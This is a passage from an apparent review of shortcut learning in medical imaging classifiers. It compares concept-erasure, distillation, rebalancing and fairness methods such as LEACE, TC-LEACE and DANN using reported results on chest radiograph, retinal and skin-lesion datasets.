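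| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

The original model made most of its errors on unusual backgrounds, but after LEACE it made most of them on usual ones. We would expect this shift if the model now used the background in reverse, as the drain example predicts, so the shift need not come from a different shortcut.

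LEACE did more damage when the link between bird and background was stronger, and left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged when the training data had no such link. On two other tasks, with a link of the same 90% strength, LEACE improved worst-group accuracy. It rose from 55.3% to 59.6% when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was sex, and from 49.7% to 67.6% when the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the shortcut was a pair of exclamation marks. In all these tests only the link between shortcut and label changed, which makes them easier than a move to a new hospital.

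### Erasers that protect the task

Holstege and colleagues propose joint subspace estimation, which trains one classifier for the background and another for the bird at the same time, and forces their directions to be perpendicular. It deletes a direction only if that direction predicts the background better than it predicts the bird.

To check for damage directly, the researchers trained a language model on sentence pairs without exclamation marks, so it had no reason to rely on them, and then erased the exclamation-mark concept. Any loss of accuracy had to come from deleting something useful. Only joint subspace estimation avoided a loss. But on the ordinary version of this task, it did no better than LEACE. They suspect that training had made the two concepts overlap in the model's features, which would undermine a method that looks for perpendicular directions.

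He and colleagues change what is erased instead. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), compares ill patients with and without drains, does the same for healthy patients, and erases both differences. It requires diagnoses to fit the eraser, but not to apply it to a new patient. Ordinary LEACE makes the average features equal between patients with and without drains, regardless of diagnosis, which resembles the condition that Veitch and colleagues warned would harm a pneumothorax detector. TC-LEACE enforces, for averages only, the condition they recommend when disease causes the appearance of the image.

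The team tested both erasers on 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin, using features from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. The rows for untreated and treated cases compare those cases with images that show neither pneumothorax nor a drain.

| AUROC for pneumothorax | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear classifier, untreated cases | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
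| Linear classifier, treated cases | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones, the same reversal as in the worked example. It also lowered the score on untreated cases. The original model had no drain to rely on in those cases, so LEACE must have removed evidence of the disease. TC-LEACE did much less damage, but neither eraser improved the detection of untreated cases.

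He et al. also tried SPLINCE, which erases the same direction as LEACE but preserves the covariance between features and diagnosis. After they retrained the linear classifier, SPLINCE's results were within 0.009 of LEACE's, so keeping more of the disease signal doesn't solve the problem.

TC-LEACE might transfer better to a new hospital, because in the simplified formula it erases **c** and leaves β**m** alone, so a change in β would not matter, although a change in how the drain looks would. But all the radiographs came from one hospital, and only about 100 of those used to fit each eraser showed a drain without pneumothorax, which is very little data for estimating a direction among 768 features.

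### What erased features still contain

Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can leave it predictable within parts of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender, for example, might be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses. In the Dunedin data, classifiers given the diagnosis could still detect drains after erasure. Their AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.771 with LEACE and to 0.767 with TC-LEACE.

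He and colleagues prove that some conflict is unavoidable for linear readers. If drains and disease are related, an eraser that keeps any linear evidence of disease can't equalise the drain and no-drain means both overall and within each diagnosis. This matters in practice when developers retrain the last layer. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was predicted correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased features, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

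Non-linear classifiers can recover much more than linear ones. After INLP reduced the linear classifier to chance on word embeddings, a small neural network still identified the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, small neural networks recovered the LEACE-erased attributes with average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

Some researchers have tried to block non-linear readers with kernels, which let a linear method draw curved boundaries. Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser fitted with one kernel protected poorly against readers that used other kernels. They conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear reader without destroying other information, unless developers know in detail how the data were generated.

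If the eraser is applied just before a linear last layer, that layer can't use any nonlinear trace of the concept that remains. If it is applied earlier, the nonlinear layers after it may recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in sequence, fitting each eraser to the features produced by the previous erasures. The guarantee at each layer still covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the eraser.

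### Erasing the source of a document

Linear erasure has worked well on collections of text. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied it to document embeddings, which are meant to place texts with similar content close together but also cluster them by language or source. The team pooled summaries of Swiss court cases in two languages and measured how often the text closest to a summary was its counterpart in the other language. For one model matching German and Italian summaries, linear erasure with LEACE raised this share from 0.18 to 0.83.

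The court summaries suit the method because cases in both languages cover similar matters, so a summary's language is a weak guide to its content and β is presumably small. The benefit was largest where the unwanted concept dominated the embeddings. The benefit disappeared for a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each.

Fan and colleagues then tested their erasers on other data. They fitted one to congressional bills and newspaper articles and another to US Supreme Court summaries from two sources, and applied both to standard benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Performance did not fall, which is evidence that an eraser need not damage unrelated material. The benchmarks measure only how well the embeddings capture content, so they don't show whether the erasers also hid the sources of the new texts.

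### Shortcut or overlap?

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, asks whether erasing age and sex from a medical model's features removes a shortcut or real evidence of disease. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, so a model might use a shortcut and flag older-looking eyes. But ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, so the signs of the disease may partly resemble the signs of age, which Sharma calls an overlap. Either the shortcut or the overlap could explain a fall in accuracy after erasure.

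Sharma studied six foundation models (large networks trained for reuse on many tasks), three applied to retinal photographs and three to chest radiographs. Three were versions of DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs, not medical images. For each model, Sharma deleted the mean-difference directions for sex and for being 60 or older, then retrained a linear disease classifier. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis. The largest losses were on PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs whose healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients. AUROC on PAPILA fell by 0.032 to 0.090, and LEACE lowered it by up to 0.124.

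To tell the explanations apart, Sharma pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age. Within these pairs, age and sex can't predict the diagnosis, so if erasure still lowers accuracy, it must be removing evidence of disease. Deleting any two directions can lower accuracy slightly, so Sharma repeats the erasure with age and sex shuffled between patients and counts only the loss beyond what the shuffled version causes. Averaging over 20 different pairings reduces the influence of chance in the matching.

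On PAPILA, matching on age alone made the loss disappear, and the models still detected glaucoma in the 79 matched pairs with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. In four other combinations, including an enlarged heart on chest radiographs in all three models, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex as well. No remaining loss exceeded 0.005, which Sharma considers the smallest effect the test can resolve. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all the losses.

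Experiments with known answers partly support this. When Sharma selected younger healthy patients to strengthen the link between age and glaucoma, the performance loss from ordinary erasure nearly doubled for one model, from 0.030 to 0.058, while the matched result barely changed. Sharma also added an artificial overlap by shifting the features of diseased eyes along the age direction. The matched test detected this overlap only weakly. In one case, it measured a loss of 0.007, compared with 0.125 for ordinary erasure, because the classifier could rebuild much of the erased signal from related features. The matched test could therefore miss a real overlap of moderate size.

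Age, like chest drains, may keep working as a shortcut at other hospitals, because older patients have more glaucoma at most of them. Whether erasing age helps at a new hospital depends on how its patients differ. Sharma did not test any fix at an outside hospital, and the matching did not account for differences in cameras or sites.

Probes were a poor guide to which models relied on age. On PAPILA, DINOv2's features contained less information about age than those of RETFound, a model trained on retinal images, yet DINOv2 lost more accuracy when Sharma erased age and sex. Sparse autoencoders did not cleanly separate glaucoma from age. Seven of the 20 RETFound latents that best predicted glaucoma were also among the 20 that best predicted age.

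Erasure with LEACE also left information about age in RETFound's features. Linear probes performed at chance afterward, but a small neural network could still predict whether a patient was 60 or older. On ODIR-5K, a larger retinal collection, the network's AUROC was 0.722 before erasure and 0.721 after. On PAPILA, it fell from 0.896 to 0.774.

Before using a foundation model, developers usually fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own task. Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound. On PAPILA, the AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A developer watching only the AUROC would have missed this change. On ODIR-5K, where age and glaucoma are less closely linked, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 but the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15. The collections differ in size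 and patient mix, and the experiment doesn't show which difference made the shortcut grow on PAPILA.

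## Controlled experiments with known shortcuts

Sharma could only infer whether the models used age as a shortcut, because age and disease were already linked in the photographs. Other researchers create the link themselves. They may add an artificial cue, such as a small square, to images of ill patients, or select real images so that most of the ill patients come from one hospital. They then know which images carry the cue and how often it agrees with the label. They can also train a second model on data without the link and compare the two to see how much the shortcut hurts performance, and so how much a fix could recover.

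Researchers can also design the test set. In a balanced test, the cue is equally common among ill and healthy patients. In a reversed test, it usually points to the wrong diagnosis. In a clean test, the researchers leave out a planted cue. These test sets usually come from the same collections as the training data, so they are not external tests.

These experiments measure dependence only on the cue that the researchers chose. Several use CheXpert, the Stanford collection of chest radiographs, in which drains often accompany pneumothorax. If researchers add squares to these images and train a model to ignore the squares, a test set without squares removes only that shortcut. The model may still rely on drains to identify pneumothorax, and the experiment would not reveal it.

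### Attribution maps and accuracy

A repaired model's attribution maps seem a natural way to judge the fix. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether models that work on new data also base their predictions on the right part of the image. They trained networks to ignore everything outside a marked region. If relying on the wrong region causes the errors, the maps and the accuracy should improve together.

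They compared five ways of doing this. GradMask measures how strongly each pixel affects the difference between the network's two output scores, and penalises any effect from outside the region. An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), does much the same with the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. ActDiff gives the network each image twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises differences between the internal features. An adversarial version trains a second network to detect from these features whether an image was shuffled, and trains the main network to prevent this. The simplest method is to train only on shuffled images and test on intact ones.

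In a toy task, networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two, but a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. Ordinary training produced an AUROC of 0. As expected, networks whose maps matched the crosses better also scored higher. However, the network trained on shuffled images learned to count crosses even though its maps still highlighted the box.

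For a more realistic test, the team combined radiographs from the NIH and PadChest collections and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from the NIH. The test set reversed this. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier models had relied on the patient's shoulder. A second task used pneumonia images taken with the beam entering through either the patient's front or back. One view went with pneumonia in 90% of the training cases, and the other view did in the test. The marked regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

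The table gives averages over ten training runs. "Map overlap" compares the most highlighted pixels with the marked region, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training method | Site reversed: AUROC | Map overlap | No site link: AUROC | View reversed: AUROC | Map overlap | No view link: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
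| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

In the site task, GradMask improved both the AUROC and the maps. Training on shuffled images raised the AUROC further without a comparable improvement in the maps, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.09) that its lead over GradMask is uncertain. In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 without improving the maps, while GradMask produced the best maps but classified no better than chance.

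Even the best fix recovered less than a third of the performance lost to the site link. One likely reason is that the circle hid only the edges of the image. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an average NIH image were each enough to identify its source, so many hospital cues would have remained inside the circle. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a shortcut inside the marked region.

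The fixes could also reduce performance when the data contained no shortcut. Without a site link, ActDiff lowered the average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63, and the result varied widely between runs. Without a view link, ActDiff, the adversarial method and training on shuffled images each lowered AUROC by at least 0.11. A developer who applies such a method as a precaution could make the model worse.

The study shows that whether a fix improves the map is not enough to decide whether to accept or reject it. The samples were small and the reversals extreme, so the study doesn't prove that maps are never informative.

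### Removing a planted concept

A test on a model's internal features can mislead in a similar way. Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images in a skin image collection. They put a timestamp on 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease, and brightened 10% of the CheXpert radiographs that showed an enlarged heart. They tested the fixes on images from the same three collections, adding the collection's cue to every test image, whatever its diagnosis.

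Two of their fixes use the artefact's concept direction. The first continues training with a penalty on any change in the prediction along that direction. The second is a projection that needs no training and resets each image's value along the direction to the average for images without the artefact. The table gives accuracy when every image contains the artefact, for a conventional image network (ResNet50) and for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

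| Network | Fix | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 28% | 62% | 44% |
| ResNet50 | Direction penalty | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| ResNet50 | Projection | 59% | 92% | 76% |
| Vision transformer | None | 27% | 42% | 25% |
| Vision transformer | Direction penalty | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| Vision transformer | Projection | 30% | 43% | 32% |

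The penalty worked well for ResNet50. The repaired network scored 86%, 97% and 82% on test images without the cue, almost the same as before the fix, so the cue now made very little difference on two of the three tasks.

The same penalty hardly helped the transformer, even though the team's measure of how sensitive the predictions were to the concept direction fell from 1.47, 0.45 and 0.38 on the three tasks to 0.00 on all of them. The artefact still affected the predictions, presumably through other features, so a developer who checked only the direction would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed. Penalising the transformer's use of the artefact's own pixels worked better for the black circle, raising accuracy to 59%, but this requires a mask showing where the artefact is.

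Projection also caused the kind of damage that concept erasure can, cutting accuracy on skin images without the circle from 85% to 42% in VGG16, an older network. A more selective version, which edits an image's features only under set conditions, such as when the artefact appears to be present, kept accuracy on these images at 84%. On images with the circle, it did about as well as the full projection (59% against 58%).

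Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to target the cue. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an April 2026 conference paper, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained an SAE on the features just before a network's last layer. They measured how strongly each latent's activity correlated with the presence of the shortcut in a set of labelled images. They then set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, rebuilt the features from the rest and passed them to the unchanged last layer.

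Their medical example was a natural shortcut, the coloured bandages in skin images. Half of the benign lesions in the data had one, compared with 0.5% of the malignant lesions, so the worst group was cancers with a bandage. With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, muting raised ResNet50's accuracy in that group from 33.5% to 74.9% and its average accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%. Worst-group accuracy was almost as high (74.3%) when all the labelled images were benign, which is useful because images of cancers with a bandage may be hard to find.

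Retraining the last layer on the same 25 images per group gave a worst-group accuracy of only 20.6%, lower than with no fix. With 200 images per group it reached 73.0%, so the SAE's main advantage was that it needed fewer labels. This advantage also depended on the network. For the older AlexNet, muting raised worst-group accuracy from 38.6% to 52.8% with 25 labels per group and to 58.9% with 200. Retraining the last layer with 200 labels per group reached 66.1%.

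The test set was balanced, with 100 images per group, but it was not external. It is also unclear how specific the muted latents were. In the waterbird task, accuracy stayed on a plateau until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of them. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the last layer didn't need most of the latents, whatever they represented. The paper doesn't report a comparison with muting latents at random, which would have helped to settle this.

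### Rebalancing and recalibration

If developers know the shortcut and have labels for it, they can show the network more of the images that break the pattern. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this with more elaborate methods. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on CheXpert images selected so that diagnosis and sex matched in 95% of cases. For a second task, detecting small deposits under the retina called drusen, they planted a cue by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail.

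Feature disentanglement splits a network's final features into two parts, one that learns to predict the disease and one that learns to predict the shortcut, and penalizes statistical dependence between them. The methods measure this dependence differently. Distance correlation compares the distances between images in one part with those in the other. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and estimating it requires an extra network. The benchmark also includes adversarial training, which keeps a single set of features.

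The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts sex from the disease features on balanced data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Effusion, original test | Effusion, reversed test | Drusen, balanced test | Drusen, reversed test | Sex predicted from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 67% |
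| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52% |

On the radiographs, no method clearly beat rebalancing, given that scores on the reversed test typically varied by several points between training runs. Rebalancing did this well even though its disease features still held a fair amount of information about sex. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing seems to have helped. Mutual information gave similar results but took 52 minutes to train on the radiographs, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

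The unrepaired network scored 0.99 on the original retinal test set, which contained no filtered images, so a clean test alone would have shown no problem. The fixes also mattered less when the link in the training data was weaker. With the planted filter, they made a clear difference only once the link reached about 90%, whereas with patient sex several methods helped at 70% to 85%. Results for one planted cue may therefore be a poor guide to how strong a natural link must be to cause harm.

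Rebalancing shows the network more of the exceptions, which are ill patients without the cue and healthy patients with it. It can't be used if the training data contains no exceptions. If there are only a few, the network may memorise them when they are repeated many times.

Kina and Petersen leave the network unchanged and recalibrate its scores separately for patients with and without drains. They measure performance by the harmonic mean of two AUROCs, one for images where drain and disease go together and one for images where they do not. Recalibration raised this mean from 0.37 to 0.73 for a standard network, while retraining the last layer reached 0.56. The test set was balanced but had only 100 images. The drain labels came from a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84, and the team kept only the images on which the classifier was most confident, so the benchmark probably favours easily visible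 drains.

The gain is also limited, because this kind of recalibration moves one group's scores relative to the other's but keeps the order of patients within each group. The AUROC among patients without drains therefore does not change. Recalibration improves only the comparison between patients with a drain and patients without one, which makes a single alarm threshold fairer to both groups. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it could correct the threshold but would not make the model better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

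### Fixes that do not name the shortcut

All of these methods need someone to identify the shortcut, and most need images labelled for it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, rely instead on a small set of trustworthy images. They train a "teacher" network on this set and a "student" network, without shortcut labels, on a much larger set that contains the shortcut. Simple classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predict the diagnosis, and a penalty pushes the student's predictions at each layer towards the teacher's.

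The team intervened inside the network because shortcuts can take effect in early layers. When they planted faint noise across whole images, the student's early layers became unusually confident about the diagnosis. With a small square, the excess confidence appeared only in later layers. On a balanced test with a square in a fixed position, a student that matched only the teacher's final output had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for one that also matched intermediate layers.

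In their main experiment, Boland and colleagues studied pneumothorax detection on CheXpert. The planted cue matched the diagnosis in every training image, but the teacher model was trained on 20% of the data, without the cue. They ran balanced and clean tests, as well as an external test on 1,000 radiographs from MIMIC, which was collected at a different institution.

| Planted cue | Training | Balanced test | Clean test | External test |
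|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Noise | With teacher | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fixed square | Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Fixed square | With teacher | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Moving square | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Moving square | With teacher | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| None | Ordinary | 0.71–0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

At the new institution, the student networks did about as well as a network trained without the cue. The skin-lesion results were similar, though the test on images from an outside collection had only 138 images. On that test, students scored 0.67 to 0.73, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 after ordinary training and 0.68 for a network trained without the cue.

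Calling this a fix for unnamed shortcuts slightly overstates what it does. Someone has to make sure that the teacher's images are free of the shortcut, which requires knowing what to look for or having some other reason to trust those images. The masks in Viviano's experiments have a similar limitation, since someone has to mark where the evidence of disease lies, even though they don't have to name the shortcut.

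Some methods need neither. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, treats the images it gets wrong as likely exceptions to the pattern, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another. Boland and colleagues used a cue that matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They measured the share of ill patients detected when the cue pointed to the right diagnosis and when it pointed to the wrong one, and took the gap between the two. For the fixed square, the gap was 0.91 after ordinary training, 0.95 with JTT, 0.33 with CutMix and 0.09 with the teacher. Pasting patches can break up a square but leaves noise across the whole image, and CutMix did not help against the noise, where the gap was 0.98.

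GroupDRO, which uses labels for the shortcut, had a gap of 0.98 on the fixed square, no better than ordinary training. This is weak evidence against methods that use shortcut labels, because Boland and colleagues ran the competing methods with recommended settings, without tuning them to these data.

A control experiment produced another method that needs no knowledge of the cue. The team removed the teacher and penalised the network for being confident at its intermediate layers. When the cue always matched the diagnosis in training, this penalty gave AUROCs on balanced CheXpert tests of 0.64 for noise, 0.68 for the fixed square and 0.67 for the moving one, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 after ordinary training. CutMix scored 0.53, 0.68 and 0.76, matching the teacher on the moving square but doing little better than guessing on noise. The confidence penalty gave more even results. However, it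 relies on shortcuts being easier to learn than disease, which is plausible for squares and noise but less certain for cues such as sex or age.

The strongest results with a named shortcut are the rises from 0.74 to 0.98 on the reversed retinal test and from 33.5% to 74.9% for cancers with bandages. These figures can't be compared directly with the teacher method's because the tasks, cues and tests all differ. Naming the cue makes large gains possible with few labels and simple tools, but among these medical experiments, only the teacher method was tested externally.

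### When a second shortcut is present

Most of these experiments include only one known shortcut, so they can't show whether fixing one makes a model rely more on another. Li and colleagues designed their 2023 Whac-A-Mole study to test this. Their UrbanCars dataset asks models to tell urban cars from country cars, and its training images contain two shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when only the background was unusual for the type of car, when only the object was, and when both were.

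Several established fixes reduced one of these losses but increased another. CutMix, for example, made networks less dependent on the object and more dependent on the background. Methods that infer hidden groups from a network's errors had similar trade-offs. Alavi's theory of partial removal explains how this can happen even when a fix does what its designers intended.

The same study introduced ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to a standard set of test photographs. Photographs of cartons in the original training data often carry a similar watermark, and many widely used networks had learned, unnoticed, to associate it with cartons. Here too, some fixes for better-known shortcuts, such as texture or background, made networks depend more on the watermark.

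Li and colleagues' own remedy trains several versions of the last layer, each on images altered to disrupt one type of cue. Another classifier sets how much weight each version gets for a new image. On UrbanCars, this reduced all the losses at the same time. The method doesn't need labels for the shortcuts in each image, but developers have to know which types of cue to disrupt, so it leaves in place any cue they haven't thought of.

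The medical studies provide much less evidence on this point. Boland and colleagues planted two cues at once, one linked to disease and the other to its absence. In most of their tests, the student's results were close to those of a network trained without either cue. However, the teacher's images contained neither cue, and a harder test would leave one in the teacher's data, as would happen if the people selecting the images overlooked it.

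Müller and Berens warn that controlling one shortcut doesn't rule out others. They point to earlier work on COVID-19 detection, in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Networks could use position markers, annotations or image borders, and could switch to another of these when researchers controlled one. Their own benchmark did not test this because each task had one shortcut.

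### How researchers chose the repaired models

Most fixes have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that researchers tune on a validation set. They also use this set to decide when to stop training. It is separate from the test set but may resemble it closely. In Viviano's experiments, the link between site and disease was reversed in both the validation and test sets, so the team could select settings that worked under the change they were testing. A developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital has no validation data that reflects conditions there.

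Boland and colleagues used validation images in which the planted cue was balanced between ill and healthy patients, and Ahsan and colleagues used a balanced set with 200 labelled images per group. Kina and Petersen's validation data contained the shortcut, but they chose settings using a score that requires knowing which patients have a drain. So even if a method can be trained without anyone identifying the shortcut, someone may still have to identify it to choose the final model.

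In one experiment without this advantage, Boland and colleagues trained on synthetic brain scans in which a subtle change in anatomy matched the diagnosis 65% of the time in the training, validation and test sets. The teacher still significantly reduced the gap in detection rates between scans where this cue matched the diagnosis and scans where it didn't, but the gap remained larger than for a network trained on scans without the cue.

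The external test on MIMIC has a different weakness. The planted squares and noise do not occur there, so the test shows that the students no longer needed them, but not what they used instead. The teacher learned from ordinary CheXpert images, which had no squares but may have included drains, and drains probably accompany pneumothorax at the second institution too. The score of 0.76 is therefore open to Zech and colleagues' objection that a network relying on drains can also score well at a new hospital.

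## External tests of models with demographic information removed

Unlike a planted square, age, sex and race are still present when a model moves to a new hospital. Medical imaging models pick up these attributes from images without being trained to, and may use them as shortcuts that lead to more missed disease in one group than in another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of chest X-ray models, many with methods meant to prevent this, and tested them on data from other hospitals. They used recorded patient attributes, not cues found with interpretability tools.

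### Adversarial removal and GroupDRO

The team compared ordinary training with five alternatives. One of these, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), is a form of adversarial training that tries to remove demographic information from a model's features. It repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. The network turns each image into features.
2. One classifier uses the features to predict the disease, and another uses them to predict the patient's group, such as an age band.
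3. Each classifier adjusts its own weights to reduce its errors.
4. The rest of the network adjusts its weights to help the disease classifier and hinder the group classifier.

The fourth step relies on gradient reversal. Training normally moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, but DANN flips the sign of the group classifier's signal before it reaches the rest of the network. That part of the network therefore minimises

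L(disease) − λL(group),

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets the strength of the removal. A variant called CDANN hides the group only among patients with the same diagnosis.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to whichever group the model performs worst on, without trying to remove anything from the features. After each batch, it multiplies every group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is that group's average error and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The network then learns to reduce the weighted error. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.6 and 0.3, a step size of 1 changes their weights to 0.57 and 0.43. The weights can collapse onto one group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to address this.

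The other two methods are simpler. ReSample balances the groups in the training data, and the last method averages the network's weights over training without using group labels.

### Five outside collections

Yang and colleagues trained models for four tasks: detecting pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, and recognising radiographs with no abnormal finding. They considered four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each pairing of task and attribute, they used six training methods with 12 settings each and ran every setting three times, producing 3,456 models. All were trained on the MIMIC collection from Boston. The outside collections differed widely from MIMIC and from one another.

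| Collection | Location | Images | No finding | Pneumothorax | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (training) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

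The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For the three diseases, this rate was the share of cases the model missed. For "no finding", it was the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model called healthy. The team compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, women with men, Black patients with White patients, and Black women with White men.

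### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

The fixes worked well on internal tests. Ordinary training produced age gaps of up to 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 20 points, and DANN and GroupDRO could close it while keeping a similar AUROC. On the "no finding" task, however, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have lower average precision and larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual rates.

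On the external tests, models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between models' internal and external fairness gaps was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Across the 16 pairs of task and attribute, the correlation was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in the remaining eight.

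Some of this unpredictability may come from the team's default of merging the five outside collections, which have very different age profiles. The table's image counts and the paper's age figures imply that the NIH supplied about 39% of the outside images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of patients over 80. Comparing age groups in the merged data therefore partly means comparing patients from different hospitals.

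In a second analysis, the team kept the collections separate and simulated a developer who has only Boston data and must choose one model to use elsewhere. They discarded models whose AUROC was well below that of the best ordinary model, chose among the rest by various criteria, and compared each chosen model's external gap with the smallest that any available model achieved. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, the models whose features revealed the least about the patient's group had smaller external gaps on average than the models with the smallest internal gaps. Among the models with the smallest internal gap from each training method, those trained with DANN had the smallest external gaps on average.

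These results are compatible. A model may show a small gap between two groups in internal tests because several influences happen to cancel out at that hospital, but they may not cancel out at another. If a model's features contain little demographic information, that information is less likely to distort its predictions at either hospital.

The evidence for DANN is narrower than the number of settings, 42, suggests. CheXpert accounts for 16 of them and is the only external dataset that records race, so all the external results on race come from it. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 results per method could not produce. These values appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples per method, and more resamples would make them even smaller. They are weak evidence that DANN would also do best at a sixth site.

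### Where an external gap comes from

Yang and colleagues also split an external fairness gap into parts. Written for women and men, their equation amounts to

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate.

Their example is an ordinary model, with no fix applied, trained on CheXpert to recognise radiographs with no finding. On CheXpert, it wrongly called ill women healthy 0.1 percentage points less often than ill men, a difference that was not significant. On MIMIC, it did so 3.2 points more often for women, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. (These changes imply a gap of 3.0 points, slightly less than the one reported.) Almost all of the gap appeared with the move to MIMIC, so a developer who tested the model only on CheXpert would have missed it.

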